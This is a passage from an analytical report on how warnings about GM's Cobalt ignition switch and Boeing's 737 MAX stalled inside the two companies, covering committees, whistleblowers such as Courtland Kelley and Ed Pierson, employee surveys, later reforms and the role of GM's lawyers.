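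The next day he told his boss that the switch was a probable cause of the airbag failures. His boss told the senior manager of Product Investigations and a GM lawyer that same day. Escalation worked well at this point. Within about 24 hours, a junior employee's finding had reached two of the people who could start a recall.

The matter then stalled with them. On 23 April the senior manager, who had test-driven a stalling Cobalt in 2005, wrote to colleagues that he had "not heard of" complaints about low torque since then. The investigator asked the electrical engineers to keep looking for other causes. In May the same GM lawyer asked a vice president to act as "executive champion", a senior sponsor who would push the matter along. GM's five-step recall procedure includes no such role. The vice president heard the electrical engineer's case on 15 May and asked for a more scientific test.

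The request was reasonable, since fish scales are a crude instrument, and the engineers met it in only a week. On 22 May they returned to a salvage yard with proper equipment and measured the switches of Cobalts, Ions and other cars. Most of the cars from the 2003 to 2007 model years had switches below the torque that GM had specified in 2001, but those built after some point in 2006 met the specification.

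### The part number that hid the repair

The engineers could not explain why the newer switches were stiffer, because as far as they could tell the switches were the same part. DeGiorgio had approved the stronger switch in April 2006 under the old part number. Engineers usually change the number to tell colleagues that a component is different. Without a new number, GM's parts records showed a single ignition switch from the first Cobalt to the last.

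This had misled investigators before the salvage-yard tests. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2014), they saw airbags fail only in the older cars and, believing that the newer cars had the same switch, concluded that the switch could not be the cause. Their conclusion followed from what they believed, but the newer cars had a different switch. The worse the old switch was, the stronger the evidence seemed that the switch was not the cause, because the newer cars did not have the same trouble.

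DeGiorgio could have corrected them. The investigator asked him in early 2012 whether any changes might explain the difference, and he said there had been none that mattered. He later claimed not to remember approving the new switch. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014), a written statement to the Senate, blames the unchanged part number for "years of confusion" and DeGiorgio's denial for further delay.

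But GM had documented the 2006 change internally, and other engineers knew of it at the time. A March 2007 note recorded that DeGiorgio had increased the "detent plunger torque force". It was filed with an inquiry into another problem on the Ion, so the investigator would have had to search a different model's records to find it.

An engineer could also have found out much more simply, by taking apart an old switch and a new one and comparing the plungers. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that GM's investigators never did this and quotes Valukas's criticism that they had missed "basic investigative steps". An expert for a dead driver's family made the comparison instead, and the family's lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with X-rays of the two switches at a deposition on 29 April 2013. The next day DeGiorgio took two switches apart himself,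 saw the difference and told two supervisors. He said they advised him to leave it to the legal department.

The part number explains much of the confusion up to the spring of 2012, but it matters much less after that. By the end of May, the engineers knew that hundreds of thousands of cars had weak switches and that a weak switch could disable the airbags. They could have warned the owners of those cars without knowing why the switches in later cars were better.

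### Meetings outside the recall process

Product Investigations promptly took the switch to the Investigation Status Review in 2005, when GM's engineers thought stalling was a nuisance. In 2012, when they knew the switch could kill people, they kept it out of that review. The group met at long intervals through the summer and autumn and into 2013, under several executive champions in turn. GM admitted in the GM Statement of Facts that some of its staff took deliberate steps to keep the switch outside the normal process, which they called working "offline", until the company could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem.

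One of the champions later explained that the meetings had moved on from finding the cause to choosing the best remedy and working out exactly which cars to recall. Some participants wanted a repair that GM could afford and customers would like, with enough parts in stock. They also wanted to give NHTSA a "complete root cause" that accounted for the difference between the older and newer cars.

The people in these meetings kept working, but on the quality of the eventual announcement, and nobody treated the cars on the road as the urgent part of the problem. Valukas told the Senate that GM's staff had shown no sense of urgency. That describes this period better than the GM nod, in which people agree to a plan and then forget about it.

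On 22 October 2012, GM's safety director and others described the company's recall process to officials at the regulator, NHTSA, as a "common global process" with standard templates, although the switch had by then been outside that process for five months. People who attended this and later meetings got the impression that the process was uniform and prompt.

The work slowed further after the X-rays appeared. In May 2013 a GM lawyer hired an outside expert to explain why only the older cars had the problem, although DeGiorgio had already seen the answer. The investigator understood that he should pause his own inquiry until the expert finished. On 22 June, while he waited, a 23-year-old man died near Roxton Pond in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt left the road and hit trees. The driver's airbag did not open, and the ignition was in "Accessory". The expert confirmed in July that the switches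 differed. GM waited again until late October, when the supplier produced documents showing that DeGiorgio had ordered the change.

The switch entered the formal recall process on 5 November 2013, after about 804 days of investigation. Two days later GM gave NHTSA another presentation to reassure the agency's head of defect investigations, who had written in July that GM was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act". Its slides included the 2012 average of 13 days from entering the process to a decision.

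That average may well have been accurate, but it could not have reflected a case like the ignition switch, which in 2012 had neither entered the process nor reached a decision. Because GM's staff worked on the switch offline, their slowest case was missing from the figures the company used to show how fast it was.

### Three more months

The three vice presidents who could order a recall met roughly once a week. GM's staff first planned to present the switch to them on 18 November 2013, but an assistant to the director of the recall process recommended a delay because the issue was complex, and the director moved the presentation to 3 December. It then slipped to 17 December. After a preliminary committee discussed the switch on the 16th, the director told one of the vice presidents that "we aren't ready for a decision", since too many questions remained about how the repair would perform.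 The vice presidents met the next day and asked for further study. They voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, 87 days after the switch had entered the process and nearly seven times the average GM had shown NHTSA.

By December, everyone involved understood that GM would have to recall the Cobalt. The director said she was worried about "execution details". She wrote that the last thing customers needed was for GM to "rush a decision, post it on the NHTSA website" and then be unable to repair their cars for some time.

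This concern was reasonable, because a recall without parts alarms owners and leaves them with the same dangerous car. Yet GM eventually issued such a recall, announcing it in February when it did not expect the first new switches until 7 April, according to a congressional memorandum that Jennings and Trautman reproduce. In the meantime, it told owners to take everything off the key ring and drive with the key alone. NHTSA reviewed GM's tests of this advice, and the Secretary of Transportation decided it was unnecessary to tell people to stop driving. GM could have given the same advice, and the reason for it, in May 2012, without spare parts or a complete root cause.

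Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle by this stage. A GM slide headed *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014) puts the cost of recalling 778,563 cars in the United States, Canada and Mexico at $41.3 million, or about $53 a car. The slide lists 23 allegations that airbags had not opened and gives the root cause as torque that "may be below specifications". The engineers had measured the torque 20 months before the vote.

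Even then GM left the Ion, the first car to have the switch, out of the recall, although the salvage-yard tests had included Ions. Some of its staff believed that differences in the Ion's electronics and switch position made the danger smaller. Others blamed the investigator, who they said had collected the Ion's crash data incorrectly and so made it look as if the car had no comparable problem. After heavy criticism in the press, GM added the Ion and three other models on 25 February.

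The prospect of facing regulators and the public probably lengthened the delay. After a vote for a recall, GM would have five days to tell NHTSA and would then face questions from the agency, reporters and customers. Staff who wanted to have all the answers ready therefore had a reason to put off the decision. The longer they waited, the worse the eventual disclosure would look. By the winter of 2013, GM's safety director was openly worried about how the "timeline" would appear to NHTSA.

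### Boeing's approver and what he did not know

At Boeing, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. According to the House report, Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly. He also had not heard of the simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

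Together, these facts come close to describing the Lion Air accident. Teal told the committee's staff that technical leaders well below his level handled that sort of detail.

Those leaders did not all have the same details either. The engineers who designed the flight controls knew that MCAS used one sensor, and some of them knew about the slow simulator run. Flight-test staff knew why the aircraft needed more help at low speed. The people who prepared the certification case worked with severity grades, which did not show how close a "hazardous" failure came to being "catastrophic". Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who dealt with the manuals and the training airlines would need, did not learn that MCAS now operated at low speeds until a simulator session in November 2016, eight months after Teal had approved the change.

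Some authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, also knew of the ten-second result. They were the people best placed to report it outside the company, but they did not tell the FAA. According to the House report, this was mostly because nothing required them to. A representative's job was to check whether a particular part of the design complied with the rules. The rules accepted the assumption that pilots would respond in about four seconds, so one slow simulator run did not count as noncompliance.

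Since 2009, Boeing's representatives had reported to managers inside the company's own certification organization, whereas many of their predecessors had dealt directly with FAA engineers. A representative with a doubt that fell outside the formal checks would naturally raise it with a Boeing manager first. If the manager was satisfied, the matter could end there without reaching the FAA. We can't infer from this what the individual representatives were thinking, and some may simply have believed that the slow run was unimportant.

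GM and Boeing therefore needed different remedies. From the spring of 2012, the people working on GM's switch had nearly all the facts they needed for a recall, but none of them took responsibility for getting one. A named person with a deadline might have helped, while another report or a better database would have done little. Boeing already had a named person, but giving him more authority would have been useless unless someone also told him about the sensor, the repeated activations and the pilot who reacted slowly.

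### Explanation or excuse

Diffused responsibility means that people in a group each feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. W. Bradley Wendel, a legal scholar who reviewed the Valukas report for Jotwell in 2015, thought this described GM well. He pointed out that GM had built its tracking systems and mixed committees to catch defects like this one. But with several committees handling parts of the same problem, no person or team was responsible for making sure something was done.

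This account fits the years before 2011 well, but it fits what came later much less well. Before 2011, the complaints about stalling, the trooper's report and the note about the stronger plunger were in different places, and nobody had the task of putting them together. But six people attended the meeting of 15 March 2012: the safety director, the senior manager of Product Investigations, the investigator, the airbag engineer and two lawyers. A group that small could easily have agreed on who would put an item on the agenda of a weekly meeting. GM's written procedure even gave that job to Product Investigations, which two of the six ran.

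Responsibility was less scattered than the number of committees suggests. When GM answered questions from Congress in September 2014, its vice president for government relations, Godown (2014), wrote that "no single person at GM" had been involved in all the events. That was probably true, strictly speaking, but the senior manager of Product Investigations was involved in many of them. He test-drove the Cobalt in June 2005 and approved the public statement that followed. He had the word "stall" removed from the service bulletin, and GM admitted that this was to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. His group dropped the airbag question in 2007. He attended the 2011 and 2012 meetings and heard about the fish-scale readings a day after his colleagues took them.

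He had no authority to order a recall or report a defect to NHTSA. That is a fair defence against the charge that he should have fixed the problem himself, but it does not explain why he failed to raise the problem at the weekly review, as his group had done in 2005 and 2007. Wendel similarly argues that GM's lawyers were experienced people whom senior management trusted, not powerless subordinates. GM apparently agreed that the committees did not excuse individuals, since it dismissed 15 employees after the Valukas report.

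Giving a decision to a single owner doesn't always solve the problem either. The ignition switch had a single owner, DeGiorgio, and he made decisions quickly. He approved a switch that failed its tests and later replaced it without telling the people who needed to know. Committees might have stopped him both times if he had been required to bring the decisions to them. GM's arrangement was close to the worst of both, because one engineer could create the hazard alone but removing it required a long series of groups.

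If Teal's account is accurate, he has a better excuse than GM's managers. He had an interest in saying he had not known, because he spoke to the committee's staff after two crashes and during a criminal investigation of Boeing. But the House staff did not find that he was lying, and a chief engineer cannot know every detail of an airliner. He could still have asked what would happen if the new MCAS activated by mistake. That was the natural question for the person approving the redesign, because it let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far. A full answer would have included the single sensor, the repeated activations and the pilot who took ten seconds.

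## Whether employees felt able to speak, before and after the scandals

Employees' fear of speaking up could have caused both the slow committees at GM and the missing facts at Boeing. Investigators found some fear at both companies, but they also found employees who pressed their warnings hard, in one case as far as the board of directors, and still did not get what they asked for.

### Courtland Kelley's deadline

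Courtland Kelley joined GM as a technician in 1983 and later ran an audit of finished cars in rail yards on their way to dealers. Bloomberg Businessweek pieced his story together from court records in June 2014, and a senator entered the article into the record of the July hearing where Valukas testified. GM had meant the audit to catch rattles, but Kelley said in 2000 that it was finding two or three significant safety defects a month. His supervisor reacted little to his reports, but when Kelley added that he might have to go to the federal government himself, the supervisor "cringed" and said he would prefer that Kelley didn't.

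In November 2001 Kelley found a Chevrolet TrailBlazer leaking fuel in a Tampa rail yard. Similar reports came in from around the country, and he traced the leaks to wrong-sized fuel-line connectors. He testified that a GM product investigator told him recalling all the cars would be "way too expensive". The investigator disputes this and says GM never considered cost when deciding on safety recalls. GM recalled about 60,000 vehicles in April 2002, partly because, according to Kelley's lawsuit, the fuel line of a GM executive's company car had ruptured on a highway.

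Dealers then told Kelley about leaks in vehicles that the recall had left out. In June 2002 he wrote a memo to his boss's boss saying that GM was "violating the law". By Kelley's account, this manager warned him that another employee's safety complaints had derailed that employee's career. Kelley toned the memo down to accuse GM only of "not properly dealing with certain safety issues", but he kept its ultimatum that he would go to the law enforcement agencies if GM did not act within 60 days. After 63 days, GM added 76,000 vehicles to the recall.

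In this case, the threat of regulatory action seems to have sped up a warning. Kelley had already asked one of GM's field investigators twice to look at the extra vehicles, and the investigator told him he had wanted a larger recall but "They shot me down." After Kelley set a deadline for his threat to go outside the company, GM more than doubled the recall. The timing does not prove that the threat caused the increase. GM said in court that the manager had reacted to the memo immediately, and it may have been planning a larger recall anyway.

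When Kelley persisted, GM told him not to concern himself with defects in other people's models, and that autumn it moved him to a "special assignment" in which, he said, he had no responsibilities. He sued in January 2003 under Michigan's whistleblower law. GM replied that the law protected only people who had suffered for speaking up, and that Kelley still had a job with the same pay and benefits. A former colleague said that Kelley "still has a job" but "doesn't have a career". Kelley's lawyer, who fell ill around that time, missed a hearing in April 2004, and the case ended without a court deciding whether GM had punished him.

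GM's argument about pay may have been correct under Michigan's legal definition of harm, but Kelley's colleagues saw him raise a real defect, get the cars recalled and then lose the work he was good at.

### The man who took over from him

One of those colleagues was Steven Oakley, who had worked for Kelley and succeeded him. In a passage quoted by WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, the Valukas report described Oakley as "reluctant to push hard on safety issues" because of what he believed had happened to Kelley. He told Valukas's team that he had felt pressure to describe a problem as one of convenience instead of safety. The convenience classification kept the Cobalt's ignition switch out of the recall process in 2005.

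Yet Oakley did not stay entirely quiet. He drafted the December 2005 service bulletin on the switch and included the word "stall", which Product Investigations then removed. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that he told Valukas this was a "hot" word at GM because it suggested that the company should recall the car, not just issue a bulletin. According to the Valukas report, GM had used the word in a February 2005 notice to dealers, but the December bulletin also went to NHTSA.

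Fear of the regulator apparently helped persuade GM to widen the TrailBlazer recall, but within four years it also led GM to remove a plain description of the danger from the Cobalt bulletin. Kelley could go to the authorities about the TrailBlazer whatever GM wrote, so the company could avoid trouble only by dealing with the fuel leaks. With the Cobalt, GM controlled what NHTSA would read in the bulletin, and changing one word was far easier than recalling the cars.

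It is hard to say how common Oakley's reluctance was. Some employees told Valukas's team that they or their colleagues hesitated to raise problems, partly because doing so could delay a new car, but only "a small number" mentioned fear of retaliation. They were talking to lawyers their employer had hired, so more may have feared retaliation than said so. Senator Barbara Boxer also cited a 2013 survey in which GM employees were reluctant to report misconduct, some for fear of retaliation. Employees described conflicting messages from the company: that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue, and that "cost is everything".

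Still, many people did speak up about the switch. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager argued in 2005 for fixing it at any cost, and in 2012 an electrical engineer reported the probable cause within a day of finding it. Lean Blog's *GM's Speak Up for Safety Program* (2014), written by a management practitioner, argued that GM's workers had spoken up for more than a decade and its leaders had not listened. This is a little too simple, since Oakley did hold back, but it fits the ignition switch case better than the view that engineers were too afraid to speak. Fear probably weakened some warnings, but there were other reasons why the strong ones failed.

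### Pressure on Boeing's authorized representatives

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure in November 2016, before the 737 MAX entered service. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, more than 520 responded. Of these, 39%, or about 200 people, said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their two roles, since a representative might be asked to develop a technical proposal for Boeing and then approve it for the FAA.

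In the same survey, 29% said they were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, according to Wall Street Journal text posted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*. More than 80% were nevertheless confident that Boeing had procedures to deal with the pressure. When members of Congress asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The 97% shows that Boeing had publicized the process well, but employees who understand it may still fear the consequences of using it, so the 29% is the better guide to whether they would.

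The survey has limits as evidence about the 737 MAX. Bloomberg's *Congress eyes internal employee survey in Boeing Max probe* notes that it covered employees working on several airliners and asked about "potential" undue pressure, which is a broad term. Most of Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually unhappy or unusually brave. Boeing's chief engineer told the committee that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response to the survey and agreed with it. Even so, some 200 of the people acting for the regulator told Boeing that their colleagues or managers pressured them. The committee got the results from a whistleblower rather than from Boeing.

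Pressure to keep to schedule was easy to see. From 2012, a countdown clock hung in the conference room where the 737 MAX programme's most senior managers held their reviews. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clocks "an excitement generator", but also said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day".

Some employees were franker with each other than with the people in charge. In February 2018 the 737 MAX simulator at London Gatwick had 180 outstanding discrepancy reports. One employee told a colleague that he wouldn't put his family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on that simulator, and asked whether the colleague would. The colleague said no. But in April another employee wrote that he had objected to the simulator schedule "repeatedly since day 1", so at least one person had complained openly. Boeing later said that the simulator problems were early ones and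 that all its 737 MAX simulators were working effectively.

### The engineer who wanted a backup for airspeed

One Boeing engineer spoke up but feared the consequences. He wanted the 737 MAX to have synthetic airspeed, which Boeing's 787 already had. It is a backup for the tubes on an aircraft's nose that measure its speed from air pressure. If the tubes fail, the computer estimates the speed from other data, such as satellite positioning and the angle of attack. Because the estimate depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, pilots could also infer from its loss that one of those sensors had failed.

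Other Boeing employees also wanted synthetic airspeed. In March 2014 an internal document proposed it for the 737 as one of eight design changes to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft. According to the document, 1,493 people on board died in loss-of-control accidents and events between 2002 and 2011. In an internal complaint filed after the crashes, the engineer said that employees had raised synthetic airspeed with managers three times, and that the managers had rejected it each time because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training.

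Boeing's emails support part of this. In February 2013 a technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would "likely jeopardize" the programme's aim of sparing airlines from simulator training. The engineer made a harsher claim in a 2020 letter to a Senate committee, but only his word supports it. He wrote that his manager had argued against the system in 2015 by saying that people had to die before Boeing would change things.

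Synthetic airspeed might not have saved either aircraft. The House staff say only that it could have given the Lion Air crew another clue, and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots correctly diagnosed the problem and still crashed. Any aircraft maker has to reject some proposed changes, and Leverkuhn told the committee that Boeing did so for reasons of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required". He also said he had not heard of the synthetic airspeed proposal.

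The Seattle Times reported that Michael Teal made the final decision, so the engineer had nobody else to persuade. Teal was both the chief project engineer and the programme's deputy manager, so he weighed the safety case while also answering for the budget and the schedule. A complaint to someone outside the programme might have helped in 2014, but by the time the engineer made one, 346 people had died. He wrote then that fear of retaliation was "high, despite all official assurances".

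### Ed Pierson's letters

When Mary Barra presented the Valukas report to GM's staff, she said she believed "in my heart" that the company would have acted properly if the information had been disclosed, according to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014). Much of the case for encouraging employees to speak up depends on that belief. At Boeing, factory manager Ed Pierson did get a warning to the company's top leadership.

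Pierson was a retired Navy captain and a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He counted 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside the factory and wrote that the workforce was exhausted. He warned that fatigue and schedule pressure had employees "deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He added that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked Campbell to stop the production line until the workers could safely finish the parked aircraft.

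Campbell replied early the next morning and agreed that quality came before schedule and that tired people should take time off. Pierson needed another five weeks to get a meeting. According to his testimony, he told Campbell that the military would stop an operation showing such signs, and Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing was then raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and it continued. Pierson took early retirement in August.

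After the Lion Air crash in October, Pierson tried several times to reach Boeing's lead investigator and then, on 19 December, wrote to Muilenburg. Nearly three weeks later, an assistant general counsel called him. On 7 February 2019 he sent that lawyer and Boeing's general counsel, Michael Luttig, a long account of the factory's problems. On 19 February he wrote to every member of the board and asked them to pass his concerns to accident investigators and regulators. None of the directors replied. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed 19 days after he wrote to them. Two days after the crash he wrote to the board again, and again received no answer.

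This warning reached Boeing's leaders and stalled there. Campbell agreed with much of it without doing what it asked, the chief executive's office turned it over to the lawyers, and the directors ignored it. Pierson saw one possible reason, telling Luttig that the question was whether Boeing's leaders had the will to "set aside pride and potential liabilities". After a crash, people suing for damages can use a former manager's letter about factory mistakes as evidence, so a chief executive has good reason to pass it to a lawyer. A lawyer can judge how the letter might affect the company in court, but is not the obvious person to find out whether tired mechanics are making mistakes.

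Boeing had another, financial reason to keep the production line moving. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that the company made $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX, which comes to $624 million to $780 million a month at peak production. The Seattle Times reported that when other workers asked for a pause that summer, managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

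However, the letters probably would not have prevented either crash. Pierson knew nothing about MCAS, and the House staff found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to the accidents. If Boeing had stopped the line in June 2018, the aircraft it built afterwards would still have had software that relied on a single sensor. His warning was also about the general condition of a factory, which a busy executive can set aside more easily than a report of a particular broken part.

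But Boeing could have checked what Pierson said. By September 2018 there were about 50 partly finished aircraft around the plant, and the number of overdue jobs on them had risen from roughly 26,600 to 31,000 in about a week. Muilenburg later testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him, but Pierson says he never heard back. When asked whether Boeing had slowed production, Muilenburg said it had not. Boeing slowed production only in April 2019, after the second crash. When it suspended production in January 2020, it cited the growing number of stored aircraft and uncertainty about when they would return to service.

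The government was not much quicker. After the second crash, Pierson wrote three times to the head of the FAA. The agency took five months to arrange an interview, and did so under pressure from both parties in Congress.

Barra may have been right about GM, because a known defect in a known set of cars is easier to act on than an exhausted workforce. But Pierson's experience shows that getting a warning to the top is not enough if nobody there has to investigate it and answer by a deadline, like the one Kelley himself set for GM.

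### What GM changed

GM launched its Speak Up for Safety programme in spring 2014. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *GM launches Speak Up for Safety program*, it was meant to reward employees for raising safety concerns and to remove "perceived and real barriers" between them and their leaders. Employees could report a problem by telephone, email or app. GM also made demonstrated commitment to safety part of their performance reviews.

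The best-known result comes from Mark Reuss, a senior GM executive, who said that fewer than 5% of reports had been anonymous and took this as proof that people wanted to do the right thing (PR Newswire, *General Motors' Ignition Switch Crisis Changed Company's Culture*). Employees who sign their names presumably do not expect to end up like Kelley. But the figure covers only those who reported something, and a worker who was really afraid might not trust an anonymous form either. It would be more informative to know how many reports led to a repair, how long GM took to decide, and what happened to the careers of the people who sent them.

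Some of GM's other changes addressed failures that investigators had documented. The company hired 35 more safety investigators; in 2011 it had left the investigation of the Cobalt's airbags to one man. It appointed Jeff Boyer as vice president for global vehicle safety, and Barra told the Senate that he could call her at any hour. When Senator Boxer questioned her, she also promised that Boyer would bring her NHTSA's inquiries about deaths. This access is useful only as long as Barra wants to hear from him.

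Barra testified that GM now treated a stall as a safety issue "until we understand what has happened". This change was less celebrated than others but may have been the most useful. In 2005 an engineer who thought stalling was dangerous had to win an argument before the matter could go further. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to treat a stall as harmless has to make the case for it. Employees then need less courage to report a stall, because doing so no longer means accusing colleagues of misjudging it.

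The 15 dismissals are harder to assess. They showed that employees could lose their jobs for inaction, which had never happened over the GM nod. They could also frighten an engineer who discovers today that he overlooked something years ago. Lean Blog had made a similar complaint in April 2014, when GM suspended two engineers, calling the suspensions a "blame the employees" game.

By the middle of June 2014, GM had recalled 20 million vehicles in North America that year. Senator Claire McCaskill called the record number of recalls "a good sign", and she was probably right that GM was clearing a backlog. But Congress, prosecutors and the press were watching the company, so we cannot infer from the recalls what its employees would do once the attention faded. A federal monitor oversaw GM's safety practices for three years under its 2015 agreement with prosecutors, who dropped the charges in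 2018. The prosecutors were evidently satisfied with GM's compliance, but that does not establish how safe employees felt speaking up.

Congress meanwhile gave car workers a financial reason to go outside the company. Under a December 2015 law, NHTSA can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An award on GM's $35 million fine would have been between $3.5 million and $10.5 million. NHTSA made its first award in November 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects in 2016 and then lost his job. The agency did not issue final rules for the programme until December 2024.

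The award to the Hyundai engineer shows that one insider can expose a serious defect, but not that the prospect of money brings others forward. A five-year wait would deter many people with a mortgage. Still, the law makes a threat like Kelley's more believable, because a manager who fails to act on a report now knows that its author could be paid millions for taking it to NHTSA.

### What Boeing changed, and the door plug

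In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with an authorized representative's work for the FAA, and let the agency fine the supervisor personally. Between May and July 2021 the FAA questioned a sample of Boeing's representatives, and 35% cited conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). The agency wrote to Boeing that the company's culture "appears to hamper" representatives from communicating openly with the FAA.

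Boeing's own surveys suggest some improvement after that. The Spokesman-Review reports that in 2019, 44% of those surveyed described undue pressure from management and 37% worried about retaliation. In 2022, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had worsened. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that in a survey the firm Integrity Lab carried out at Boeing's request, 24.1% had some concern about retaliation.

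This is some of the best evidence from either company, because Boeing asked the same kind of employee similar questions over several years. Worry about retaliation fell by about a third from its 2019 level, but that level was unusually high, and 2019 was the year of the second crash and the grounding. Worry was only about five percentage points lower than the 29% recorded in 2016, before most people had heard of MCAS, and a change in the wording of the questions could account for that difference. After two crashes and a new law, nearly one in four of the people who act for the FAA inside Boeing still had some fear of speaking up.

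The 2020 law also required outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture. Their panel held more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture, and found that some employees doubted the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel credited Boeing with reorganizing the authorized representatives so that managers had fewer chances to interfere. But it warned that managers could still punish a representative through pay or through the rankings that decide who is laid off. Protecting salaries alone would not be enough, since Kelley lost his prospects even though he kept his pay.

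On 5 January 2024, while the experts were finishing their work, a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, a few minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived. Workers at Renton had opened the plug during assembly so that others could repair rivets. Nobody recorded that it had been open or put back the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the procedure for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA's supervision.

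The door plug failure came close to what Pierson had told Campbell to expect from the same factory, though it does not support his suspicions about the two crashes. It also shows a weakness in programmes that rely on people to speak up, because employees can report missing bolts only if they notice the problem. Here, a routine record of the work would have helped more than employees' willingness to speak up.

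Reports rose steeply after the accident. Boeing said its internal Speak Up system received over 500% more reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The FAA received more than ten times as many reports from Boeing whistleblowers in the first five months of 2024 as in all of 2023. Both increases could mean that employees had become more confident, that the factory had more defects, or that news coverage of the accident had reminded employees that the channels existed. The increase in reports to the FAA could even be a bad sign for Boeing, since employees who trust the company's own system have less need to go to the regulator.

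In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If this is right, the representative judged the aircraft honestly and the FAA found out about the pressure, both of which are improvements on 2016. But about 200 representatives had described the same kind of pressure in the 2016 survey, and Congress had outlawed it almost three years before the alleged incident.

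## What lawyers and lawsuits did to the warning at GM

GM's in-house lawyers had less to fear from pressing a warning than Courtland Kelley or Steven Oakley. Senior management trusted them, and one of them attended the weekly meeting where the recall procedure began. They also saw evidence that most engineers did not, because the legal department received the claims of people hurt in Cobalts and the families of those killed. In 2011 and 2012 the lawyers used that evidence to get the airbag failures investigated, but in 2013 the way they handled one lawsuit delayed the investigation for months.

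### What the claims files held

GM's legal department had separate groups of lawyers for safety matters and product liability lawsuits, according to *A Failure to Start*, an ACC Docket article by Evan Slavitt, general counsel of another company. Both groups had members on the committees that decided whether to settle a case. Engineers and claims administrators helped them.

A legal claim gives a manufacturer a reason to examine one crash closely. By the end of 2005, GM faced several lawsuits over deaths in Cobalts and Ions whose airbags had not opened. Early in 2006, its own lawyers and its outside counsel advised that GM's engineers had no solid technical explanation for this. That was a reason for a lawyer defending the company to settle, but it was also a safety warning, because a manufacturer that can't explain why one airbag didn't open can't tell which other cars will fail in the same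 way.

The engineer who began listing Cobalt airbag failures in 2007 worked mainly with GM's lawyers. He started the list because of questions from NHTSA, but he learned about many of the crashes by helping to evaluate claims. An in-house lawyer also attended a May 2009 meeting where the airbag module's supplier named an ignition in the "Off" position as a possible cause. That was more than two years before the lawyers took the problem to Product Investigations.

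The legal department even had the answer in its files. According to MPR News, the Wisconsin trooper who examined the 2006 crash had found GM's bulletin about the switch and five complaints to the government about Cobalts stalling on the road, three of them from drivers whose legs had touched the ignition or key chain. Valukas told the Senate that GM's claims administrator put the trooper's report in what the company called a "rumor file", and that GM sent a copy to NHTSA in 2007. Nobody in the legal department opened it again until 2014. GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, said the usual search terms would not have found it.

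### The Tennessee case and the lawyers' meetings

In December 2009, a 25-year-old nursing student died in Tennessee in a head-on collision in her 2006 Cobalt. Her airbags did not open, and the car's module had recorded the ignition as "Off". By early 2011, according to the GM Statement of Facts filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, a GM engineer had explained to the legal staff that the module loses power when the ignition is off and the airbags then fail. The engineer blamed an "anomaly" in the crash-sensing system.

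The anomaly exposed GM to punitive damages, and three months later GM settled the Tennessee case. A few days before the settlement, a 15-year-old girl crashed her mother's 2007 Cobalt in South Carolina. The airbag did not deploy, and she was badly hurt. The ignition was in "Accessory", and GM's engineers suspected the same anomaly. The settlement removed the risk of a verdict in the Tennessee case but did nothing about the other cars.

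The GM lawyer responsible for airbag claims saw this and worried that Product Investigations was paying too little attention to the anomaly, which nobody at GM had yet traced to the weak switch. Members of the legal department then took what the GM Statement of Facts calls the "unusual step" of arranging a meeting with the investigators for 27 July 2011. When the investigation made little progress, the airbag lawyer called a second meeting for 15 March 2012. Two weeks after that meeting, engineers were measuring keys in a salvage yard. In May, another GM lawyer, who advised engineers on recalls, asked a vice president to become the executive champion.

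This is the best evidence that civil liability sped up the warning. The recall procedure had dropped the airbag question in 2007, and the claims brought it back. It is impossible to say whether the airbag lawyer worried more about damages or about the people in the photographs. Either way, a lawyer who handles every claim of one type can compare crashes that an engineer might hear about only one at a time.

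### The Virginia case and the missing word

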